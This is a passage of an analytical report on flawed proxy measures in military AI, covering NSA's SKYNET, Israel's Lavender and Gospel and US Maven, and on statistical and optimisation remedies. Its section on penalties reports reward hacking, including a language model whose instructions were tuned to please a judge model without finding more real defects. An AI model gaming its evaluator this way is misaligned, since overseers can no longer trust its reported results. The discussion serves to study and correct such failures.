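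The NSA had only seven known couriers. It trained a model to tell six of their phones from 100,000 randomly chosen ones, checked how highly the model scored the seventh, and repeated this with each courier left out in turn. It assumed the random phones all belonged to innocent people, which is reasonable when couriers are so rare. The best method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision rules.

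The slides report false alarms at the score threshold that caught half of the couriers. They also give the number of highest-scoring phones that the agency had already "tasked", or chosen to monitor.

| Examples of couriers used in training | Innocent phones flagged | Already monitored, in top 500 | Already monitored, in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random order) | 50% | 0.64 expected | 0.13 expected |
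| Known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Known couriers and phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

These are large improvements on chance, but 0.18% of 55 million is 99,000 people, and 0.008% is 4,400. The share of couriers caught is also very uncertain, because a score that catches half of seven couriers could plausibly catch anywhere from 18% to 82% of all couriers, even if the seven were typical. They may not have been, since they were only the ones the agency had managed to identify.

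Another weakness of the extra examples in the last row is that the NSA chose them partly by travel patterns, which the model already used as a feature. The agency searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the phone numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. By another measure in the slides, how high the model ranked couriers, the results became slightly worse.

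The agency took the 21 monitored phones as a sign that it was on the right track. But analysts already suspected those phones, so the test has the same flaw as scoring the air-base software against analysts' flags. It also doesn't show whether the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

Among the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the highest-scoring one belonged to a man the agency identified as an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide also lists him as a member of al-Qaeda but gives no evidence. A reporter who travels to meet militants may well have phone records like a courier's. The theory of extremal failure would predict this, because the top 500 phones are about one in every 110,000, and people with such unusual travel may have unusual jobs.

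Patrick Ball, a statistician who has testified in war-crimes trials, criticised the programme in 2016. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that there were too few known terrorists to train and test the model, and that the results were worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. The first criticism is right. The second does not apply to the couriers, because the agency tested each one on a model trained without that courier's data. It may apply to the innocent people's phones, since it is unclear whether the NSA tested the model on the same 100,000 phones it had used in training. If it did, the real false-alarm rate would be higher than the measured one.

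Ball's remarks appeared in an Ars Technica article that connected the programme with deaths from drone strikes. SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?* doubted that connection, with good reason. The slides describe an experiment in finding phones to monitor, and an agency that kills a courier loses the trail to his leader. During those years, American forces did reportedly strike people because of patterns in their behaviour, but the slides do not link SKYNET to any strike.

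The slides therefore reveal a fault in the proxy and its test, but they do not show how carefully analysts later reviewed the names. A false alarm that leads to surveillance is a serious intrusion, but an analyst can discover the mistake by watching the person, whereas after a strike it is too late to correct it.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's military has used two tools in Gaza that are closer to the decision to attack, Lavender for people and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) for buildings and other objects. The goal of both is to find lawful military targets. Most of what outsiders know about the tools' use comes from anonymous Israeli officers who spoke to journalists, and the military disputes much of it.

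*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call, is the main report on Lavender. It says that the army used the system to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects, with little human oversight. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, cites reported figures of at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war and an error rate of 10%. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

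The army probably treated analysts' opinions as the truth. If so, the 10% leaves out any mistakes that Lavender and the analysts both made. Some training labels may also have been wrong. Fortune (2024) repeats a source's claim that the training data for Hamas operatives included civil defence workers, though it could not verify the sources. A model trained on such labels would learn to flag other people who live and communicate like civil defence workers.

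Lavender's inputs are uncertain. Common Dreams quotes features suggested by an Israeli intelligence commander who had written a book in favour of such systems, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. Whether or not Lavender used these, they show how a proxy can weaken when the setting changes. Frequent moves might be suspicious in peacetime, but in a war people move because they are fleeing.

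An officer called B., quoted by Common Dreams, said he spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target and checked that the person was a man. He said he "had zero added value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

The check was also poorly suited to catching the errors. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. A reviewer who confirms only that the person is male will miss all of those mistakes, and so will any additional reviewers who do the same check.

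The military rejects this description. Its own account (IDF, 2024, last updated in October 2026) describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An analyst must examine the case independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike. In a reply to the Guardian, the IDF also said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

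The two sides contradict each other about whether Lavender makes predictions. Their accounts of the review process may describe different things, since the military sets out its rules and B. described what he did. Neither has released records that would let outsiders check how long reviews took or how often analysts rejected a name. If B.'s account is accurate and typical, the worst failure was in the review, because the army reportedly knew that some of the names were wrong and gave its officers no real chance to find them. The labels and the use of phones to identify people would be faults in the proxy.

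Gospel has a different proxy. The military says it suggests objects for an analyst to investigate. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the military's stated aim is a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and a human analyst's. This is a sensible safeguard if the analyst works alone and the results are then compared. But it is still a test of agreement, and an analyst who has already seen the recommendation may agree too easily.

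The best-known figure for Gospel's output comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said that the military used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year and that the machine had produced 100 in a single day, half of which were attacked (quoted in van der Hoeven, *AI picks targets in Gaza war*). A year at that pace would have raised output 730-fold, but Kochavi was describing one day. One of the journalists' sources, quoted by Common Dreams, compared the work to a factory.

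A factory's output is useful because customers want the product, but a list of targets is useful only if the targets are lawful and attacking them weakens the enemy. The number of targets measures neither. Like the number of boats searched off Vietnam, it can rise while the average value falls. Analysts who had time for 50 targets presumably chose the most important ones, so the next several thousand were probably less important. The increase could still be an achievement if Gospel found valuable targets that people had missed, but the military would have to report the results of the attacks to show this.

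### From a phone to a lawful target

SKYNET and, if the officers' accounts are right, Lavender both depend on a chain of inferences. The software collects data from a phone. Analysts infer who carries it, then what that person's contacts and movements mean, and then whether he belongs to an armed group or intends to take part in an attack. Each step can fail in its own way. If four steps were each right 90% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the chain would be right only 66% of the time.

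Accurate data about a phone can still lead to a wrong conclusion about its owner. Two people may call the same militant every week, one to take orders and the other because he is the militant's brother. More precise call records would not distinguish them. Intent is even harder to judge, as it was for the guards at the air base.

According to the Holland Michel report for the ICRC, all decision-support software relies on assumptions that give meaning to measurable things, and more complex tasks require more assumptions. In older, rule-based systems, programmers write these assumptions. Machine-learning systems can form them from training data, where they are hard for users to see. The ICRC gives the example that biased software could put people who carry weapons legitimately, such as police officers, at greater risk.

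The report also warns about software that merges several analyses into one recommendation. Previously, one analyst might have identified the phone's owner, another assessed his contacts and a third confirmed his location, and each could object to a weak step. If a single program does all of this and gives a score of 0.9, the officer who receives it can only decide whether to trust the program. People tend to trust machines too much (automation bias), especially when they get the answer they expected.

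### Whether numbers displace judgement

The law of war also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. This rule of proportionality gives no formula for weighing the two, so commanders must use their judgement. Some scholars of the law of war argue that numerical estimates have begun to replace that judgement, and that faster software will make this worse.

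One example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", which American forces used for years. It was the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. In some operations it was zero, and in others reportedly 30. The cut-off determined who made the decision and was never meant to define what was lawful.

Suppose a strike needs a superior's approval only if planners expect it to kill more than ten civilians, and they expect each of two strikes to kill nine. One would kill the general in charge of an offensive, and the other a lookout. Neither needs approval, although the second would almost certainly be unlawful. Critics fear that a commander who works with such a cut-off every day will come to treat anything below it as acceptable. A planner who gets an estimate of 11 also has a reason to look for assumptions that bring it down to ten. The Pentagon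 had dropped these cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018.

The critics also argue that starting with a casualty estimate can lead commanders to make decisions in the wrong order. Commanders must first take every feasible precaution to avoid harming civilians, such as waiting or choosing a smaller weapon, and only then judge whether the remaining harm is excessive. If a system gives them an estimate of nine deaths at the start, they may consider whether that number is acceptable before they consider whether they could prevent all of the deaths.

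Some of the models behind these estimates ignore secondary explosions and the later effects of destroying services that civilians depend on. Estimates of how many people are present can also rely on proxies. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes an Israeli tool that used mobile-phone data to monitor evacuation in Gaza. If a tool of this kind counts phones in place of people, a district where nobody can charge a phone will look empty even if people are still there.

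The evidence that software weakens commanders' judgement is mostly indirect. Psychologists have shown that people stay close to the first number they see, and in one medical study doctors became worse at detecting cancer after working with AI support. Commanders may react the same way, but these findings do not show how strongly.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for decision-support software, pointing out that large staffs without it have made terrible mistakes, such as the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Software can give commanders a fuller picture of where civilians are and reduce the errors people make when they copy data by hand. They accept many of the critics' worries, including automation bias, and add that officers may stop checking facts because they assume the software has already done so. They conclude that the effect on civilians will depend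 largely on how well leaders implement and oversee the systems.

Both sides have a point, and they disagree partly about what people do with the numbers. Planners can compare an estimate with what happened, which they can't do with an unrecorded judgement. If they expect two civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes and 600 civilians die, that is three times as many as they estimated, and they can correct their next estimates. The critics themselves recommend such comparisons. Without them, nobody knows how wrong an estimate is, even if it looks precise.

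The law does not remove the need for this check. The Israeli military told the Guardian that commanders judge proportionality on the information available before a strike, not on its results. This is the right way to judge a commander, who cannot know the future, but a method of estimation can be tested only by comparing its estimates with results. In the example, each commander may have acted reasonably on the first day. By the hundredth strike, commanders who had seen the results could no longer reasonably rely on the same estimates.

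### American targeting software in 2026

The main American system is Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, without much success. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people using it could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. The system had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it.

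American forces then used AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, wrote that such tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. Press reports describe Maven as key to the campaign's fast pace. These sources show that AI saved time, but not which targets the software suggested, how often people rejected its suggestions, or how many of those suggestions were wrong.

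The comparison of 20 people with 2,000 measures labour, not how well either team chose targets. The Army could use the spare staff to check targets more carefully, which could help civilians. If it used them only to strike more targets, each one might get less attention. The ICRC notes that militaries have themselves recognised slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

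Cooper's assurance about human decisions, like the Israeli rules, does not establish what the person deciding has the time and information to check. The figures on speed and staffing also do not show whether American forces compared the software's suggestions with later findings about civilian harm. A useful comparison would need a record of each suggestion, the expected harm, the reviewer's decision and the result, with somebody outside the unit counting the dead. It would also have to include strikes that nobody complained about, to avoid selective labels. Without such evidence, it is impossible to say whether the American system has made targeting safer, or whether any fault in it lies in its proxies, the pressure for speed or human review.

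## Ways to correct or contain a proxy

Even careful reviewers can catch only some of the errors that a faulty proxy causes. Developers can also choose a better proxy, use a few true outcomes to correct the existing one, or limit how hard a system optimises it. Each method needs some information about the goal from outside the proxy, which armed forces can get for some uses but not others.

### Testing the link before training

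The easiest remedy is for developers to write down, before any training, how the label is supposed to depend on the goal and what else could change the label. At the air base, the label is supposed to come about in three steps: a hostile driver behaves oddly, an analyst notices, and the analyst flags the vehicle. The second step is doubtful, because what an analyst notices also depends on which camera feed is on the screen.

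If flags depended only on behaviour, the same behaviour would be flagged equally often on every road. The contractor can test this by having staff drive in the same suspicious way 100 times on each of two roads, without warning the analysts. If the analysts flag 60 drives on one road and 40 on the other, the gap of 20 percentage points is larger than the margin of error of about 14, so the flags partly reflect where the analysts were looking. The contractor should then change the label, much as the makers of the health-cost tool did. One option is to have analysts review equal amounts of footage from every road.

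The test is independent of the flags because the contractor knows what each driver did. But it measures only whether analysts notice acted behaviour, and real attackers may behave differently. Armed forces can run such tests on their own analysts, sensors and procedures whenever they like, but they can't reproduce an enemy's intentions in them.

One test may not be enough, because a label can become more or less accurate once somebody acts on it. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) compares cost with medical need in the same health-cost data. Across all patients, cost wrongly indicated high need in 37% of those who did not have it, and missed 38% of those who did. Among patients already in the care programme, the figures were 64% and 13%. This fits the idea that closer supervision raises costs, even for people who are no sicker.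 Patients outside the programme had almost the same error rates as the whole population, so testing everyone together would have hidden the difference.

### Correcting many proxy values with a few true outcomes

Sometimes an organisation has a proxy value for every case and can afford to check a few of them. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced, combines the two to estimate an average. In the notation used so far, the estimate is

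average M over all cases − average (M − G) over the checked cases.

The second term estimates the proxy's average error. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose a model flags 8% of 1,000 vehicles, and guards inspect 50 vehicles chosen at random. The model flags 5 of those 50 (10%), but the guards find only 2 threats (4%). The model overstates the rate by 6 percentage points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 vehicles is 8 − 6 = 2%.

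The margin of error for a 95% confidence interval is

1.96 × √(variance of (M − G)/n + variance of M/N),

where n is the number of checked cases and N is the number of others. With 50 inspections, the first term dominates. If the model flagged both of the true threats, M − G is 1 for three vehicles and 0 for the other 47. Its variance is 0.056, and the margin comes to 6.8 points. If the model missed both threats, the margin is 10.4 points.

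The 50 inspections alone give an estimate of 4% with a margin of 5.4 points, so the correction made the answer less precise here. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), when the checked cases are a small share of the total, predictions improve precision only if their variance is less than twice their covariance with the true outcomes. The vehicle model raises too many false alarms to meet that condition.

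A later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the model's output by a weight λ between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 leaves the model out of the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the original correction. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.4, assuming the model flagged both threats.

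| Method | Estimated share of threats | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections alone | 4% | 5.4 points |
| Full correction | 2% | 6.8 points |
| Correction with a weight of 0.4 | 3.2% | 4.3 points |

The gain is modest. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) puts the saving in checked cases at roughly R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the model explains. Here R² is about 0.37, so 50 inspections with the model give about the same precision as 80 without it. All three intervals extend below zero, which is impossible for a share of vehicles and suggests that the formula is unreliable with only two threats in the sample. An exact calculation from the inspections alone gives a range from 0.5% to 13.7%.

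Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method by hiding most of the outcomes in data where they knew them all. To show that the Amazon had lost forest between 2000 and 2015, they needed 21 checked plots of land when they used predictions from satellite images, and 35 without them. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 checked images with predictions and 449 without. When they treated the predictions as true outcomes, their intervals missed the right answer in every application.

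The method makes no assumption about the quality of the model, but it depends heavily on how people choose the cases to check. Suppose the guards inspect 50 vehicles, all of them flagged, and find that 40% are threats. The model flagged 100% of this sample, so the correction is 60 points and the estimated rate is 8 − 60 = −52%. Most biased samples give a more plausible wrong answer. Song and colleagues simulated a biased sample with housing data by making expensive houses more likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the recorded prices.

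The guards can search some kinds of vehicle more often than others. They could search half of the flagged vehicles and one in 50 of the others, choosing at random within each group, and then count each searched vehicle twice if it was flagged and 50 times if it wasn't. This works as long as they know the rates and no group has a rate of zero.

The checked cases must also be new to the model. In another test, Song and colleagues trained the model partly on the same 1,000 labelled houses they then used for the correction. Their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time for three of the four quantities they estimated.

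Correcting a proxy with random inspections is difficult at an air base gate because threats are rare. If one vehicle in 10,000 is hostile, 50 random inspections have a 0.5% chance of finding even one. Even a perfect correction would give only the overall rate of threats, not which vehicles are hostile.

The method suits damage assessment better, because destroyed targets are common. If analysts grade 1,000 strikes from satellite images and investigators visit a random 100 of the sites, the analysts can use the visits to correct the overall success rate. But if investigators can reach only the sites in captured territory, the sample is not random, and the strikes may have worked best there. Maintenance is easier still, because a navy can pull a random sample of parts and measure their wear in a workshop.

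### Predicting slow outcomes, and the surrogate paradox

Random checks don't help when the outcome won't be known for years. In those cases, researchers sometimes use a surrogate index, which combines several early measurements to forecast the outcome. Susan Athey and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 to estimate the effects of a treatment or policy.

Suppose an air force wants to know whether a new course for mechanics raises the share of their repairs that last two years. Using earlier mechanics' exam marks, first-month errors and repair records, it fits an equation in which each exam mark adds 0.5 percentage points to that share and each early error subtracts 2. It then randomly assigns new recruits to the old course or the new one. If those on the new course score 6 marks higher and make one fewer error on average, the equation predicts an improvement of 0.5 × 6 + 2 × 1 = 5 percentage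 points, two years before anyone can measure it.

The forecast assumes that the course affects lasting repairs only through the measurements in the index, and that the old equation still holds. If the new instructors teach to the exam, marks will rise without any gain in skill, and the index will overstate the benefit.

The best evidence comes from Netflix. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) reports a study of 200 Netflix experiments that compared forecasts based on 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The two were consistent 95% of the time. Of the changes that the index would have approved, 79% deserved approval, so about one in five would have been a mistake. Netflix had hundreds of comparisons and waited only nine weeks for the outcome. Armed forces could build similar records for training, recruitment and maintenance, but it would be much harder to justify using the index to predict how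 a bombing campaign would affect a peace settlement.

A treatment can also improve a proxy but harm the goal, even when the proxy predicts the goal. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with many irregular beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of these drugs suppressed the irregular beats but raised the death rate.

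The paradox can arise because the treatment also affects the goal in ways that don't involve the proxy. Suppose that in past records, every ten extra shops open in a town's market were followed by two fewer attacks over the next year. An army posts soldiers at the market, and ten more shops open. If the soldiers attract five attacks, the town suffers three more attacks than before, even though the proxy, the number of open shops, improved.

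A treatment can also raise the proxy and lower the goal without affecting the goal by a second route, if its effects differ from place to place. Suppose a programme raises the proxy by 1 in nine districts and lowers it by 2 in a tenth. The goal rises by 1 in each of the nine but falls by 20 in the tenth, where it is much more sensitive to the proxy. On average the proxy rises by 0.7 and the goal falls by 1.1, even though the two move in the same direction in every district.

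Amudala's PROXIMA is a score for how far a proxy can be trusted in decisions like these. It takes a set of past experiments in which both the proxy and the slow outcome are known, and computes

R = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F).

C is the correlation between the effects on the proxy and the effects on the outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects had the same sign. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moved in the opposite direction to the overall outcome. For one proxy in an advertising dataset, C was 0.71, D was 1 and F was 0.13, which gives a score of 0.80. In a video dataset, the best proxies scored 0.62, mostly because F was 0.68.

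Amudala reports that decisions based on the best proxies agreed with the right ones 98.4% of the time, but the test was too easy for this to mean much. He made the 50 advertising experiments by dividing one large trial at random, and the right decision was "yes" in all 50. In the video dataset it was "yes" in 29 of 30. Approving everything without looking at any proxy would have done exactly as well. Choosing proxies by correlation alone also led to the same picks.

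The fragility rate is still worth computing, because it can alert people to groups in which a proxy has problems despite a good average. The total score is harder to interpret, since a proxy that pointed the wrong way in every advertising experiment still scored 0.35. An armed force would also need dozens of comparable experiments with known outcomes to compute any of these measures.

### Modelling the error itself

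If developers know how the labels go wrong, they may be able to undo the errors mathematically. Let a be the share of harmless vehicles that analysts flag, and b the share of hostile ones they miss. If a share p of some type of vehicle is hostile, analysts will flag (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) of that type. Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − a)/(1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a type that analysts flag 24% of the time is hostile 20% of the time.

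Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into training. Let L₁ be the penalty for a guess if the vehicle is hostile, and L₀ the penalty if it is harmless. The training software cannot see which is true, so it uses these penalties instead:

- for a flagged vehicle: ((1 − a)L₁ − bL₀)/(1 − a − b)
- for an unflagged vehicle: ((1 − b)L₀ − aL₁)/(1 − a − b)

With the same error rates, analysts flag a hostile vehicle 80% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × (0.9L₁ − 0.2L₀)/0.7 + 0.2 × (0.8L₀ − 0.1L₁)/0.7. The L₀ terms cancel, leaving L₁, the penalty the true label would have given. The same happens for harmless vehicles.

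One method uses separate error rates for each decision, such as enrolling a patient or not, because the decision can change both the outcome and the accuracy of the label. It also gives more weight to cases of a kind that rarely received that decision. The model then predicts what would happen to everyone under that decision. The method requires records of everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of receiving each decision.

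Guerdan and colleagues estimate the error rates from "anchors", which are cases where the truth is already known. If the base's own fuel lorries are certainly harmless and analysts flag 10% of them, then a is 0.1. If analysts flagged 80% of the vehicles later found to carry explosives, they missed 20%, so b is 0.2. Known overall rates can also serve as anchors. The method assumes that analysts make mistakes equally often on every kind of vehicle, which is doubtful for lorries they see every day. It can be combined with methods that let error rates vary, but then more rates have to be estimated.

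In simulations with 60,000 cases, models trained on the true outcomes were right about 77% of the time. The corrected models reached 73% to 75% when the researchers supplied the real error rates, and 65% to 69% when they had to estimate them. Models that ignored either the label errors or the effect of decisions stopped improving by 50,000 cases. The researchers also used data from trials of health insurance and job training, but created the label errors themselves by flipping true labels at random. The results show that the correction works when errors follow the assumed pattern, but provide little evidence about whether real errors follow it.

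When threats are rare, a small mistake about the error rates can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose one vehicle in 10,000 is hostile and the false-positive rate, a, is 0.1, but the contractor believes it is 0.09. Analysts flag 10.007% of vehicles, and the formula gives an estimate of 1.4% hostile, about 140 times too high.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) offers a more flexible approach. It treats the true outcome as unknown and uses probabilities to describe how that outcome produces the label. In its model of diabetes, each person has a hidden severity, and has the disease if that severity is above zero. A doctor diagnoses the disease only if the severity is above a second, higher threshold, which is higher still for people without health insurance.

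Suppose a group's severity follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centred on −1. The share with diabetes is 1/(1 + e¹), or 27%. If the threshold for a diagnosis is 1, only 1/(1 + e²), or 12%, are diagnosed. An ordinary model trained on diagnoses would give people in this group a risk of 12%.

Diagnoses alone are not enough to determine the threshold, because a group with few diagnoses may be healthy or may seldom see a doctor. Mikhaeil and colleagues take the missing information from public health research on how common diabetes is. Where such research is weak, they recommend trying a range of thresholds to see how much the predictions change. If the ranking of patients reverses within the plausible range, the label is not good enough for the decision. They present their examples as demonstrations, not case studies.

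This approach suits some military labels, because armed forces can study their own people. The staged drives would measure how the analysts' threshold for raising a flag differs between the two roads. For labels that depend on an enemy's habits, a range of assumptions may be the best available.

### Penalties for moving too far

The remaining methods leave the proxy as it is and restrain the system that optimises it. Besides early stopping, the most common restraint is a penalty for departing from a trusted starting model. Developers of chatbots usually maximise

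average reward − β × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of change used in the experiments on reward models. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales. With β = 1, an answer that scores 2 points more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it. With β = 0.5, it becomes 55 times as likely.

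If the goal and the error are independent and normal, each with a variance of 1, this solution raises the average of each by 1/β, so weakening the penalty keeps improving the goal. Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this result for independent, light-tailed errors.

They also prove that the penalty can fail when the error has a heavy tail. A model can then get a very high average reward by occasionally producing a vastly overrated answer, which barely increases the divergence. Suppose the chance of an original answer scoring above x is 1/x³. The table shows two ways of raising the average reward by 10 points. The last column gives another measure of change, the chi-squared divergence.

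| Score of the overrated answer | Original chance | New chance | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

In the second row, the model behaves as before 99,999 times in 100,000, so it serves the goal no better than the starting model. Yet it gains 10 points of reward with almost no penalty. If the error were normally distributed, an answer scoring 1,000 would be so improbable under the starting model that using it once in 100 times would produce a divergence of about 5,000.

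Kwa and colleagues tested whether this threatens real systems by examining two open-source reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated, but using the best example 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, for a divergence of over 13. So the danger did not appear in these models. Their proof shows that bad solutions exist, but training may not find them. They add that capping the reward would prevent the extreme case, and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

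The chi-squared divergence in the last column would have caught both exploits. To compute it, developers divide how often the new system does each thing by how often the old one did it, subtract 1, square the result, and average over the old system's behaviour. The divergence grows very large when something the old system rarely did becomes common. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a penalty based on this divergence. It covers the situations an agent gets into as well as the actions it chooses, because small changes at each step can lead to entirely new situations. In simulated tasks, training with this penalty often achieved a higher true reward than training with a Kullback–Leibler penalty, and the results depended less on the penalty's exact strength.

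Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent against the worst true reward that would be consistent with what is known. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the old behaviour, and measure both in standard deviations. If the new behaviour raises the proxy by u, the true reward changes by at least

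r × u − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − u²),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The first term is the part of the true reward that moves with the proxy, and the second is the most that could go wrong with the rest. With r = 0.8, u = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent moves further away for the same gain in proxy, so that χ² = 5, the guarantee becomes a possible loss of 0.4. In five simulated environments, their agents had better worst-case results than agents trained with the earlier penalty.

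The guarantee covers only behaviour that the old system sometimes showed, and it depends on the correlation r, which developers need true outcomes to calculate. If they estimate r at 0.8 from 50 cases, the real value could plausibly be 0.67, and the guaranteed gain of 0.2 would then become a possible loss of 0.07.

Penalties on training also fail to limit optimisation that happens without retraining. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that looked for defects while a second model judged its explanations. A change to the first model's written instructions copied vocabulary the judge favoured, which raised the share of explanations that passed from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not change. Nobody had retrained the model, so a penalty on training could not have prevented this. Limiting the length of instructions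 would not reliably help either, because one line can greatly change a model's behaviour.

Wahi also shows that distance alone does not determine how vulnerable a system is. A system can move far in a direction where the proxy is accurate, or move slightly and reach a flaw in it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends combining limits on change with repairs to the reward, since reducing optimisation pressure does not make a bad signal reliable. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias, such as a preference for long answers, can redirect the pressure to another.

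An armed force could use a penalty to keep a planning agent close to the plans that experienced officers make. Applying the penalty requires records of those plans but not data on true outcomes, which is needed only to choose the right strength for the penalty. The penalty does not restrain an enemy who is studying the same proxy.

### Choosing at random from the good options

A quantilizer limits optimisation more directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor, as an alternative to software that always picks the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer starts with a pool of options that people consider reasonably safe, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1).

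A quantilizer can make no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the pool. If one plan in 10,000 would be a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing a disaster, even if the disastrous plans score highest. Software that always took the top score would then choose one every time. More generally, if the hidden harm of plans in the pool averages k, the hidden harm of the quantilizer's choices averages at most k/q. Lowering q weakens this guarantee, though it raises the average score of the chosen plans.

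This bound assumes that the proxy never underrates a plan. Suppose nine plans in ten have a hidden benefit of 1 and the rest each have a hidden cost of 9. The net hidden cost averages zero across the pool, but if the bad plans have the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks only those. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends the guarantee to cases where hidden benefits have a known limit, and shows that there is no guarantee if they are unlimited.

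Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, using records of people playing. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximising agents in all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat copying the human players without any selection only with the hopping robot, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied. Part of the problem was that each quantilizer had to learn from a limited number of examples, 380 for pinball.

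*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted pool would come from. Military staffs could build one from plans that officers wrote for exercises, and a planning tool could choose among the best tenth. The guarantee would then be only as good as those officers' habits. If they had spent years trying to raise body counts, their plans would pass on their mistakes.

### Combining several proxies

If several proxies have unrelated errors, averaging them cancels some of the error. In the earlier calculation, an option with a score of 4 had an expected goal value of 2 when the goal and the error each had a variance of 1. If that score is instead the average of four such proxies, the error variance drops to 0.25, and the expected goal value rises to 4/1.25 = 3.2.

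Averaging proxies does not cancel the errors they share. If half of each proxy's error variance comes from a cause common to all four, the expected goal value is only about 2.5, and adding more proxies could not raise it above 2.7. Averaging also does not remove rare, huge errors. If four proxies give an option scores of 3, 3, 3 and 1,000, the average is about 252, while the median is 3. If every proxy leaves out the same part of the goal, no way of combining them will recover it.

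In 2025, Majka and El-Mhamdi still listed rules for combining proxies as future work. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) proposes one way to do this for language models, by pooling several models and weighting them using a small number of answers whose true rewards are known. This method also needs some true outcomes, but far fewer than training a new model would.

Armed forces often have several kinds of sensor, which helps because a camera and a weighbridge are unlikely to make the same mistake. How the scores are combined matters when an enemy is trying to get through. If the air base averages them, an attacker can offset an overloaded lorry with a clean number plate and calm driving. If it stops every vehicle that scores high on at least one of the three measures, the attacker has to defeat all three, but the guards get more false alarms. Three independent measures that each wrongly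 flag 1% of harmless vehicles would together flag almost 3%.

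## What defence rules require of training data and tests

Armed forces have rules for developing and testing AI, but a contractor could follow many of them and still deliver a system trained on the wrong target. If the specification contains the same wrong target, tests against it cannot reveal the fault. A rule can expose this fault only if it requires someone to compare the target with the goal.

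The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers AI in sensors, autonomous systems, planning software and personnel tools. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to follow as far as possible.

### From a requirement to a trained model

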